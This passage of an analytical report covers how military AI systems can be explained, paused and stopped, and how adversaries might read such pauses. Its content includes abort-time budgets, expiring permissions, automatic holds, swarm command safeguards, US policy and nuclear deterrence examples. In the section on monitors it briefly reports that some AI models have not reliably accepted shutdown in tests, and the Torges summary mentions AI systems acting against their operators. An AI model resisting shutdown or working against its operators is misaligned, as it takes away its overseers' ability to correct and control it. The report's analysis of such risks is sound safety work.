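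Faithfulness matters less when the reader can check an argument independently. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, which may be why explanations helped with the logic problems. But when a model writes that a pattern of radio traffic "suggests preparation for an attack", the reader often has nothing to check the claim against and has to trust that the pattern is what actually led to the model's conclusion.

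### Tested reliability or explainability?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to know when a system will fail more than they need to know why. Many autonomous weapons use little or no AI. An anti-radar missile, for example, homes in on a particular kind of radio signal, and a crew that can predict what it will do needs no explanation. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads explanations during the mission. Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes.

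When a person does supervise the system, Wood argues that an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the factors behind the decision, while a complete one will take too long to read and may require an engineer's training to understand. Explanations can also be misleading. Wood cites a photograph of a dog for which the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute". An officer who saw only the second heatmap would find the highlighted area sensible and might miss that the label was absurd.

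Wood instead proposes training people with one particular system until they know its habits, as a handler knows a military dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by the family dog but doubts that a written guide to them would help a stranger. The danger is that commanders treat explainability as a box to tick and assign operators who have never worked with the system.

One reply is that a tested error rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) ask how well target-recognition models perform under data drift, when inputs gradually change after training. Both work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, and they want governments to have access to the inner workings of commercial systems. They admit, however, that explanations often get worse under the same changes, so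 data drift is a problem for both sides of the dispute.

An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Suppose a system correctly identifies 98 per cent of ordinary vehicles but only 40 per cent of decoys. If tests include no decoys, its measured accuracy will be 98 per cent. If the enemy then makes 30 per cent of the vehicles decoys, accuracy falls to about 81 per cent. A heatmap might show an operator that the system was reacting to a painted outline, but an enemy who knew about the heatmap could design decoys to account for it.

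An error rate also doesn't show which outputs are wrong. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, an officer deciding whether to report an attack still needs to know whether this warning is one of the errors. Wood would answer that an experienced handler can often tell. That seems right when people use a system every day and soon see whether it was correct. But an early-warning officer may spend a whole career without seeing a real attack, and so would know only how the system behaves in peacetime.

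Claims of reliability can also persuade people more than they should, as Kahn and colleagues found with the West Point cadets.

Wood's argument is convincing for weapons that act too fast for anyone to review. Even in the submarine example, the heatmap might be more valuable to an engineer than to the officer, because the engineer can add whaling boats to the training data and correct the fault on every submarine, whereas the officer resolves only one case. The argument is weaker for rare decisions that could start a war. Nobody can test a system on enough real examples of these to produce a meaningful error rate, so the officer needs evidence about the particular case.

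### Seconds, minutes and days

Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, compare underwater vehicles, which may have to identify a mine or a threat immediately, with satellites, whose operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision. Meerveld and Lindelauf recommend confidence levels and fail-safe mechanisms for underwater vehicles, and detailed reviews before and after the mission for satellites.

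An operator who has only seconds to decide can use a calibrated score, a plain warning that the system is unsure, and a safe default that applies if nobody responds. A 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute in total, so reading an explanation of that length would have taken nearly half their time.

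An officer who has several minutes can look at a heatmap, enlarge the original image or ask for a reading from another sensor. The display should make conflicts between sensors obvious, because people in the used-car experiment did not act on conflicts. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability, but they have not yet tested this.

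When analysts have days, they can run counterfactual tests, check a model's written reasoning line by line and trace each claim to its source. Most intelligence reports allow at least some of these checks. Provenance may matter more for reports than any other kind of explanation, because the reader usually has no image to enlarge or sensor to consult. In the case of the Chinese ship, a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led someone to question the report before the military started preparing to board.

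*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use sources by giving 208 participants eight claims to check, each with an AI verdict and two source documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants accepted 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, and written explanations did not significantly change how often they relied on the AI. Participants said they had used the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other information.

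Written explanations made people check less. Without them, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had them. This did not lead to significantly more mistakes, but participants had up to five minutes for each claim and the documents were on the screen. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on them. A military that wants officers to check sources should therefore put the relevant passage next to the claim.

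Participants also wanted to know who had written the documents, but Warren and colleagues had deliberately hidden the names. Without them, some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. An intelligence service often has to hide its sources too, but it could still give the type of source, the date and whether software had drawn the conclusion. For the school in Minab, the date of the underlying record would have been the most useful of these.

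The citations an AI gives can be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences. Newer systems can do much better, and *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews one whose citations were 96 per cent accurate. At that rate, a report with 50 citations would contain two bad ones on average, and if errors are independent, only about one such report in eight would have none. The same review found no system that combined tracing every claim, giving calibrated confidence levels, showing where sources disagreed and having an analyst check the result. It also found no study that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions.

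An accurate citation can still point to a source that is wrong, and several citations can trace back to a single source. If a chatbot takes a claim from a web page and an analyst repeats it in a report, another chatbot may cite the page and the report as independent confirmation. Provenance records would prevent this only if they traced the claim back to the web page.

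## How can a military system be built so that it can be paused?

A military system can be paused most dependably if it is built to stop unless someone with authority tells it to continue. A system that carries on until it is ordered to stop will do harm whenever people react too slowly or an enemy jams the radio link. But stopping by default lets an enemy switch the system off by cutting the link. That risk is probably acceptable for most attacks, but it often is not for missile defence.

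### A time budget

Every harmful act has a moment after which no order can prevent it. The time left before that moment is the abort limit. If a missile is 120 seconds from its target and needs 30 seconds to turn away, its abort limit is 90 seconds. People can stop it only if:

noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting < abort limit

Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to notice a problem and 60 seconds to understand it. A commander then takes 30 seconds to decide, and the order takes 5 seconds to reach the missile. The order arrives after 115 seconds, which is 25 seconds too late. The table shows the effects of some design changes, with all times in seconds.

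| Design | Notice | Understand | Decide | Transmit | Total | Abort limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 115 | 90 |
| Alarm when sensors disagree | 5 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 100 | 90 |
| Alarm, and the operator may stop the missile alone | 5 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 90 |
| Alarm that turns the missile away automatically | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Original, with a route 60 seconds longer | 20 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 115 | 150 |

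A faster radio link could save at most five seconds, because people spend most of the time understanding the problem and deciding what to do. With only an alarm added, the order still arrives 10 seconds late, but it arrives in time if the operator doesn't have to ask the commander. Turning the missile away automatically saves far more time, because people can work out the problem afterwards. They still need 90 seconds to understand and decide, so the missile must be able to circle for at least that long. A longer route also works, but only for problems that appear early in the flight.

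A system that meets its time budget on average can still miss it often. If the total time follows a bell curve with an average of 80 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, the order will miss the 90-second limit about 31 per cent of the time. For the order to arrive in time 95 per cent of the time, the average would have to fall to about 57 seconds. Deciding can also take much longer than planned, as in the USS Gettysburg incident, when minutes passed without an order. A realistic budget would come from timing tired crews who face several alarms at once.

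### Permission that runs out

Requiring approval for each engagement is the simplest default, but it controls only the moment of firing. A cruise missile that takes an hour to arrive may need to be stopped long after someone approved the launch. Approval can also be too slow. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator has three seconds to approve each interception.

A permission that expires also makes it possible to stop a system after launch. In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command applied this principle to its nuclear bombers, first calling it "fail-safe" and later "positive control". Bombers that took off on a warning flew to a fixed point and turned back unless they received an authenticated order to continue, so a bomber whose radio failed would turn back. A drone can follow the same rule if its software requires a new permission every few minutes.

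The difficulty is choosing how long each permission should last. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can travel almost 17 kilometres on a ten-minute permission after its operator loses contact, but less than 2 kilometres on a one-minute permission. However, someone renewing one-minute permissions for 20 drones would have to approve one every three seconds, and would soon approve them by reflex. An enemy could also turn the drones back by jamming the link for only a minute. A sensible compromise would be to use short permissions near the border of a state not yet at war and longer ones elsewhere.

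A weapon can also have built-in limits on where it may go, how long it may operate and how many targets it may attack. These limits work without a communications link. Planners can use the time budget to set the area limit. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers nearly 29 kilometres in the 115 seconds that people need to stop it, so an exclusion zone along a neutral border should be at least that wide. The area limit fails if the enemy feeds the weapon false satellite-navigation signals. A time limit based on a clock inside the weapon is harder to defeat, so it makes a good backup.

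Capping the number of targets a weapon can attack limits the damage from a fault. A weapon with a cap of three can hit at most three wrong targets, though even one may be enough to widen a war.

### Automatic holds and safe states

An automatic hold stops a system when something unusual happens, such as two sensors disagreeing about a target or a battery firing faster than its commander planned. The monitor that triggers it should be separate from the AI and much simpler, so that engineers can test it thoroughly. The F-16 fighter uses such a monitor to prevent crashes. Software compares the jet's path with a map of the ground, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It waits until the last moment so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying.

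False alarms are a serious problem for military holds. A monitor that checks a system every second makes 14,400 checks in a four-hour mission. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the system will stop needlessly about 1.4 times per mission, and its crew will want to disconnect the monitor. At a rate of one in a million, the system would stop needlessly on about one mission in 70, but a monitor made less sensitive to reach that rate would probably miss more real faults.

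Monitors also miss errors that look normal. The strike on the school in Minab might not have triggered a hold, because an outdated record can look exactly like a current one. A monitor that watches each component separately would miss a flash war. To catch one, it would have to track the exchange between the two sides and trigger a hold when, say, one side's software takes three hostile steps within a minute without a person's approval. Some AI models have not reliably accepted shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the monitor and the off switch outside the model's control.

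After a hold, the system needs a safe state in which it can wait. What counts as safe depends on the system.

| System | Possible safe state | Danger of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | Halts and locks its weapon | The enemy captures or destroys it |
| Drone | Circles, then returns to base | It runs out of fuel or reveals the base |
| Cruise missile | Disarms and crashes in an empty area | The wreck causes harm or exposes technology |
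| Ship's air defence | Returns to manual firing | The crew cannot keep up with an attack |
| Targeting software | Freezes its list of targets | Staff keep using old copies |
| Attacking computer code | Stops spreading | Half-finished changes leave a network broken |

Switching off targeting software does not recall what it has already produced, so it is harder to pause than its lack of an engine or warhead suggests. Shutting down the chatbot would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship once the analyst had sent it out. Operators can pause such a system properly only if they can find every copy of a doubtful output and warn the people acting on it, which is another use for provenance records.

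### Who can stop it and who can restart it

An enemy who could forge a stop order could disarm a force during a battle. A weapon should therefore accept only orders with a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. Each order also needs a number or time stamp, because an enemy could otherwise record a genuine order and rebroadcast it later. Forged orders to resume are even more dangerous, because they could restart an attack after a government had told its rival that the attack was over.

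For most attacking weapons, stopping should be easier than resuming. Suppose two officers each respond before the deadline 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. A stop will succeed 99 per cent of the time if either officer can order it, but only 81 per cent of the time if both must. A two-person rule works better for resuming, because if each officer would wrongly approve a restart 10 per cent of the time, again independently, both would do so only 1 per cent of the time.

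To launch American land-based nuclear missiles, two officers in a launch centre must turn their keys together, and a second launch centre normally has to send its own command. Other crews in the squadron can block a launch they believe is invalid. However, when many people have the power to stop a system, a saboteur or a frightened officer can use it too. On a ship under attack, wrongly stopping a weapon may lead to more deaths than wrongly firing it, so the power to stop should be more limited there.

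Anyone restarting a system should first check why it stopped and whether its information is still current. A vehicle that was a valid target before a two-hour pause may now be carrying refugees. Designers should also avoid timers that resume an attack automatically, because the attack would then go ahead even if no operator had approved it.

### Missile defence, weapons in flight and jamming

Missile defence leaves the least time. A sea-skimming missile comes over a ship's horizon roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in a little over 80 seconds, and at 800 metres a second, in about 30. The 115-second process would be too slow for either. Human control therefore has to come earlier, when the crew decides whether to switch on automatic firing, in which directions, and against what kinds of object. Pausing then means taking the system out of automatic mode whenever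 the threat allows, which the Patriot crew that killed an American pilot in 2003 had not done.

A weapon in flight is easier to stop if it has a two-way link, as newer Tomahawk cruise missiles do. Test rockets carry explosives that a safety officer can set off if they stray, but American nuclear missiles on alert do not. An enemy who obtained the destruct code could use it to defeat a retaliatory strike. This risk matters less for ordinary missiles, since losing a few would not leave a country defenceless. After India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan publicly asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked.

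Designers must decide whether a weapon stops or carries on when jamming cuts its link to the operator. If it carries on, nobody can correct it, but if it stops, jamming becomes an easy defence against it. One compromise is to let the weapon keep flying and gathering information but not attack. Designers can also use a link that the enemy cannot easily jam. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, though the cable limits their range and can snap.

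An enemy can also exploit predictable behaviour. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer later claimed that Iran had jammed its link and fed it false positions until it landed. American officials blamed a malfunction. Whoever is right, a drone that flies home when it loses contact needs a way to navigate that does not depend on signals the enemy can fake.

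### Swarms and single points of failure

Swarms make all of these problems worse. If each drone has a 95 per cent chance of receiving a stop order, an average of ten drones in a swarm of 200 will miss it. Sending the order three times would almost certainly reach them all if each attempt were independent, but a jammer that blocks the first attempt will probably block the others too. Drones can relay the order to one another, but a forged order could spread the same way. Expiring permissions are therefore more important for swarms than for single weapons.

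*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how drone swarms could also change the chain of command. A lead drone receives a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides it into movements and attacks for the others. Further layers of software could direct the lead drones, leaving a person only at the top. In a human force, officers at each level can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse an illegal one. Automating those levels removes these opportunities to pause.

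Nuclear forces faced a similar concentration of power, and Torges proposes adapting three of their safeguards:

- **Integrity of command** ensures that weapons obey only genuine orders, through cryptographic authentication and well-protected communications.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach, and avoids a single weakness shared by the whole force.
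- **Soundness of command** guards against bad orders that are genuine. It requires more than one party to commit the force, or lets those lower down refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Torges is mainly worried about hacking, coups and AI systems that act against their operators, and containment works better against those dangers than against escalation. Suppose one lead computer controls 1,000 drones and an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of seizing it. If 20 computers control 50 drones each, and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of seizing each computer, the expected loss is still ten drones. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing the whole force becomes negligible, but the chance of losing at least one group rises to 18 per cent. Dividing control this way helps prevent a coup, which needs a large share of the force, but it could make escalation more likely if 50 drones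 attacking a neighbour would be enough to start a war.

A single button that stops everything also conflicts with containment, because anyone who seized it could disable the entire force. Giving separate groups their own stop keys would reduce this danger but make it slower to halt the whole force. Designers should at least ensure that the stop channel can carry only stop commands, so that an enemy who seized it could halt the drones but not redirect them.

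Torges expects commanders to adopt integrity and containment willingly because both protect their control, and to resist soundness because it constrains them. That resistance would make escalation harder to prevent, because a leader acting on a false warning gives a genuine order, which only a second person or a refusal further down the chain of command can stop.

### What a five-second halt did in 2010

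The best-known example of an automatic pause that seems to have worked came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At about 2.45 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds in the futures contract at the centre of the fall. The two US market regulators later found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during those seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

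Buyers might have returned without the halt, and the halt did not stabilise the rest of the market. Many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier. A market-wide circuit breaker already existed, but the fall did not meet the conditions to trigger it.

US exchanges now have circuit breakers for individual shares and for the whole market. They pause a share for five minutes if its price is stuck at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. They halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again if it falls by 13 per cent, unless it is nearly closing time. If it falls by 20 per cent, they close for the day. These market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020. Military designers could copy the fixed triggers, the graduated responses, and the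 use of restart rules that everyone knows beforehand.

An automatic pause can also backfire if people know what triggers it. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, after traders hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. A commander who expected an automatic pause might similarly fire before it took effect.

The most serious flaw in comparing a military pause to a financial one is that nobody can halt both sides in a war. Enemy forces can move during a pause, whereas traders' holdings stay as they were. Everyone in a market sees the same price, but two governments may disagree about whether a crisis is getting worse. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades of May 2010 afterwards, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. A military pause therefore has to work earlier than a financial one, and mostly by controlling one side's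 own weapons.

### What US policy requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The directive also includes the department's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

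These requirements are sound, but they do not guarantee that somebody can stop every weapon in time. Under the directive, "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop before they cause unacceptable damage, are only one type of autonomous weapon. The directive also sets no limit on how long deactivation may take. The rule about time and area might not prevent a weapon from quickly hitting the wrong ship inside the permitted zone.

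The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control, provided they target equipment rather than people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Exempting defensive systems is reasonable because they have so little time to respond, but weapons of this kind shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

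The larger gap is that the directive excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not itself a weapon. It therefore does not cover decision-support software such as Maven, even when that software proposes the target. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes that the Pentagon extend the directive to such software and require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target, and readable records of the system's reasoning. These requirements would help people catch errors, but they do not include a way to suspend the software.

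*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the directive adopted that definition, its rules on deactivation could apply to the software that links those steps. The Pentagon would then have to decide what deactivation means for a system used by thousands of people at once.

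The directive's text is also due to change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

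The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in the Small Wars Journal (2026). A government has good reason to forbid a company from switching off its weapons during a war. But a supplier may be the first to discover a fault that affects every copy of a model, and waiting for approval would delay a pause. The Pentagon could reduce the delay by naming an official who has the authority to order a halt and whom suppliers can reach at any hour.

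Congress may impose stricter rules. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also ban using autonomous weapons or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems worked against a realistic enemy, although the year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

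The draft borrows much from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill would require a way to end the use of force and a way to take manual control when an enemy jams or deceives a system, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. These requirements are hard to write. A weapon designed without a communications link could comply even though nobody could stop it, yet the qualification is understandable because an operator cannot take manual control of a distant drone through a jammed link. A better rule would require a drone to end its attack automatically if it loses contact for longer than a stated time, and would allow exceptions only if someone justifies them.

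The House committee's version is less detailed, but it does address decision support. A defence analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said the proposal would mean "some kind of governance" for the systems that planned strikes in the Iran war. The Arms Control Association described the legislation's path through Congress as uncertain. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

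### Suspending a system after grave harm

Some proposals concern pauses of days or weeks rather than seconds. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the AI system involved from similar missions. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and the approval process, and the military would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new features until it has fixed the problem.

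The law already requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. This duty does not require them to stop using the software that proposed the attack. Hudson also cites a recommendation by the International Committee of the Red Cross that militaries retest or suspend AI systems when their reliability, safety or legality is in doubt.

A stop rule would come too late to prevent the first mistaken strike, but it could prevent the next one, which a rival would find harder to accept as an accident. The main objection is that a broad suspension could be impractical or even harmful. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If one strike in 1,000 caused grave harm, the rule would be triggered 13 or 14 times in such a campaign. Planners might make more mistakes working without the software. An enemy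 would also have a reason to fake evidence of civilian deaths.

Suspending only the suspect part of a system would answer much of this objection. After the Minab strike, for example, the military could have immediately suspended strikes on every target whose record was older than the latest satellite image of the site, while continuing to attack the rest. That would have required a database that could sort targets by the date of their evidence and an officer with the authority to suspend strikes on a whole category at once.

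## Would an adversary be reassured by a pause or exploit it?

A pause is more likely to reassure an adversary that knows about it if the pausing state could still defend itself and retaliate afterwards. If the delay would leave that state's forces open to destruction, the pause may tempt the adversary to attack, and the state's own frightened leaders may abandon it. In experiments, people respond mildly when they lose a machine but harshly when a rival's machine kills somebody.

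### The fear of being attacked first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked how two rational governments could be drawn into a war neither wanted. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Schelling considered whether such fears could multiply. Suppose each side has a 10 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of risk that the other side will attack raises that chance by half a point. Each side's chance of attacking then settles at 20 per cent, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If each point of risk adds 0.8 points instead, the chance settles at 50 per cent.

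This multiplication does not follow automatically between rational players. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling derived it by assuming that both sides had imperfect warning systems, which could mistake a seagull for a bomber or the reverse. A frightened government reacts to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has good reason to react to weaker evidence too.

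A known delay can weaken this cycle because the rival no longer has to fear an attack caused by a few minutes of bad data. If each point of danger added only 0.2 points, the chance of attack in the example would settle at 12.5 per cent. But a rival that already wants to attack also learns that it will have those minutes to act before the other side responds. The more it could destroy in that time, the more tempting an attack becomes.

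### When is it better to wait?

Suppose a government receives a warning of attack and has to choose between striking back immediately and waiting. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, E the loss from striking back at a false alarm, and L the additional loss from waiting if the attack is real. L leaves out damage that would happen whatever the government did. Waiting is better when:

(1 − p)E > pL

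Waiting is better when p, the probability of a real attack, is below E/(E + L). With E at 100, that threshold is 83 per cent if L is 20 and 25 per cent if L is 300. The same warning can therefore justify waiting in a country where L is low and an immediate strike in one where L is high.

Survivable forces, such as submarines that an enemy cannot find, make pausing less dangerous because they keep L low. Schelling (1960) made a similar argument about accidental war, treating secure deterrent forces as insurance. This argument can favour larger forces. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker can reduce the other side to 100 by firing all of its own. If both have 400, it would need 800 to do the same. In this example, a treaty limiting each side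 to 200 missiles would make waiting more dangerous than one allowing 400.

Even a state with secure forces should not always wait. In the earlier false-alarm example, an alarm was right about 1 per cent of the time in peacetime and 91 per cent of the time in a severe crisis. Waiting is better if L is below 9,900 in peacetime, but only if L is below about 10 in the crisis, so even the state with L at 20 should then strike back. However, the rule treats waiting as a single choice and leaves out what leaders may learn while they wait. If radar will confirm or contradict the warning in five minutes, and the state can still retaliate afterwards, it makes sense to wait.

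The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that AI could erode confidence in second-strike forces and cause more false alarms. Under the rule, less secure forces raise L, which favours striking early, but more false alarms make any one alarm less likely to be true, which favours waiting. The danger is that leaders will worry about their forces without realising that their alarms have become less reliable.

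The rule also leaves out how a known policy affects the rival's behavior. Suppose that in 100 crises a state would receive five false alarms and suffer two real attacks. Striking back at a false alarm causes a loss of 100, and so does a real attack if the state responds at once. Always responding at once therefore leads to a total loss of 700. If the state always waits and L is 20, each real attack causes a loss of 120, for a total of 240. Waiting would have to increase the number of attacks from two to nearly six before it became the worse policy. If L is 300, each attack causes a loss of 400, for a total of 800, and waiting is worse unless it makes attacks rarer.

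### Is human delay a weakness?

Militaries have good reasons to want speed. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using Maven in an American army corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that this pressure reinforces itself, because as AI speeds up combat, people find it harder to keep up and militaries hand over more decisions. Its example of automatic retaliation is MonsterMind, an American programme for detecting cyberattacks. Some suggested that the programme could one day strike back without human involvement. If several countries adopted automatic retaliation, a false alarm could set off a flash war.

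The case for speed is strongest once fighting has started, both in missile defence and in attacks on mobile launchers, which may escape if a commander takes an hour to approve a strike. A state usually loses much less by taking an hour to decide whether a border incident was deliberate. A military could therefore automate its missile defences and still require a slow human decision before it attacks another country's territory.

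Those who see human control as reassuring argue that rivals share an interest in avoiding an unintended war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even the United States and China might agree to keep people involved in early warning. This seems plausible, but human control reassures a rival only if it believes the people in charge are cautious. A rival that thinks they are looking for an excuse to attack will not be much reassured that they approve every strike.

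### Perimeter

The Soviet Union tried to relieve the pressure to launch early by partly automating its retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", came into service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Once leaders had switched it on, if sensors detected the radiation, shaking and air pressure of a nuclear explosion and the system had lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch passed to officers in a protected bunker. They could fire command missiles that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

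Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, thought that Perimeter made hasty decisions less likely. He argued, according to The Citizen's *Dead Hand’s nuclear revenge*, that leaders who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, because the country would retaliate even if they died. In terms of the rule, Perimeter lowered L. If it cut L from 300 to 20, the rule would support waiting at any probability below 83 per cent, instead of below 25 per cent.

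The logic is sound, but there is no public record of a crisis in which Soviet leaders waited because they had Perimeter. The system also created a new way for a war to start, because it could falsely indicate an attack. RAND lists this as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict with Russia. For example, a heavy conventional attack on Moscow could cut communications, shake the ground and convince the officers in the bunker that a nuclear war had begun, though radiation sensors might still show that it had not.

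The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. The system still calmed Soviet leaders, who knew about it, but it did nothing to reduce American leaders' fear of a hasty Soviet launch because they had not heard of it.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) discusses a 2019 proposal for an American equivalent. Its supporters, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles could destroy the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation. One objection is that such a system would have almost no real data to learn from, and biased data could make it worse than useless. In the 1980s, the Soviets used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it mostly information that confirmed their suspicions. Its output contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983.

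The United States also has less need for such a system, because its missile submarines are very hard to find. The weak point is that no one might survive to give them orders. A president can reduce that risk by authorising other people to act in an emergency, as presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did. Delegating to officers has its own dangers, but an officer may at least notice that a warning makes no sense.

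### A machine that will not back down

A government might also automate its response in order to frighten a rival. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that the first can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated nuclear launch could work in the same way, because a computer would carry out a suicidal threat unless somebody had programmed it to take the consequences into account.

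They tested this with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants read a vague threat and then an explicit threat of nuclear attack. In some versions of the explicit threat, President Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the others, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack.

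Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points compared with the explicit threat under Putin's control. The share strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 11 to 20 per cent. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

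The results from 117 British members of parliament were different. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or the machine was in control, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Russia when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have expected voters to forgive a retreat from such an unprecedented threat.

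The experiment made the automated threat unusually easy to believe by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Russia had switched the system on. In a real crisis, a rival could suspect that a hidden override still existed. So a state has much the same problem whether it wants to convince a rival that it cannot stop or that it has stopped.

Automating a threat can make a rival back down more often and still cause more wars. Suppose a rival gives in to a human-controlled threat in 80 crises out of 100, and the leader carries out the threat in one-fifth of the other 20, which leads to four wars. If automation makes the rival give in 90 times but always carries out the threat in the other ten, it leads to ten wars, before counting false alarms. Adding a pause would give the leader a chance to back down, but the threat would be much less credible if the rival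 knew about the pause. Governments that automate to make their threats more credible will therefore be reluctant to advertise an override.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Waiting is politically easier when nobody has died. Lin-Greenberg tested this in war games with 28 people who had military experience. In the scenario, which used two invented countries, Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Participants worked in seven teams and had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a plane whose four crew members had died. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) dates the games to 2017.

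All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." One team that lost a drone agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," and the drone teams proposed responses such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

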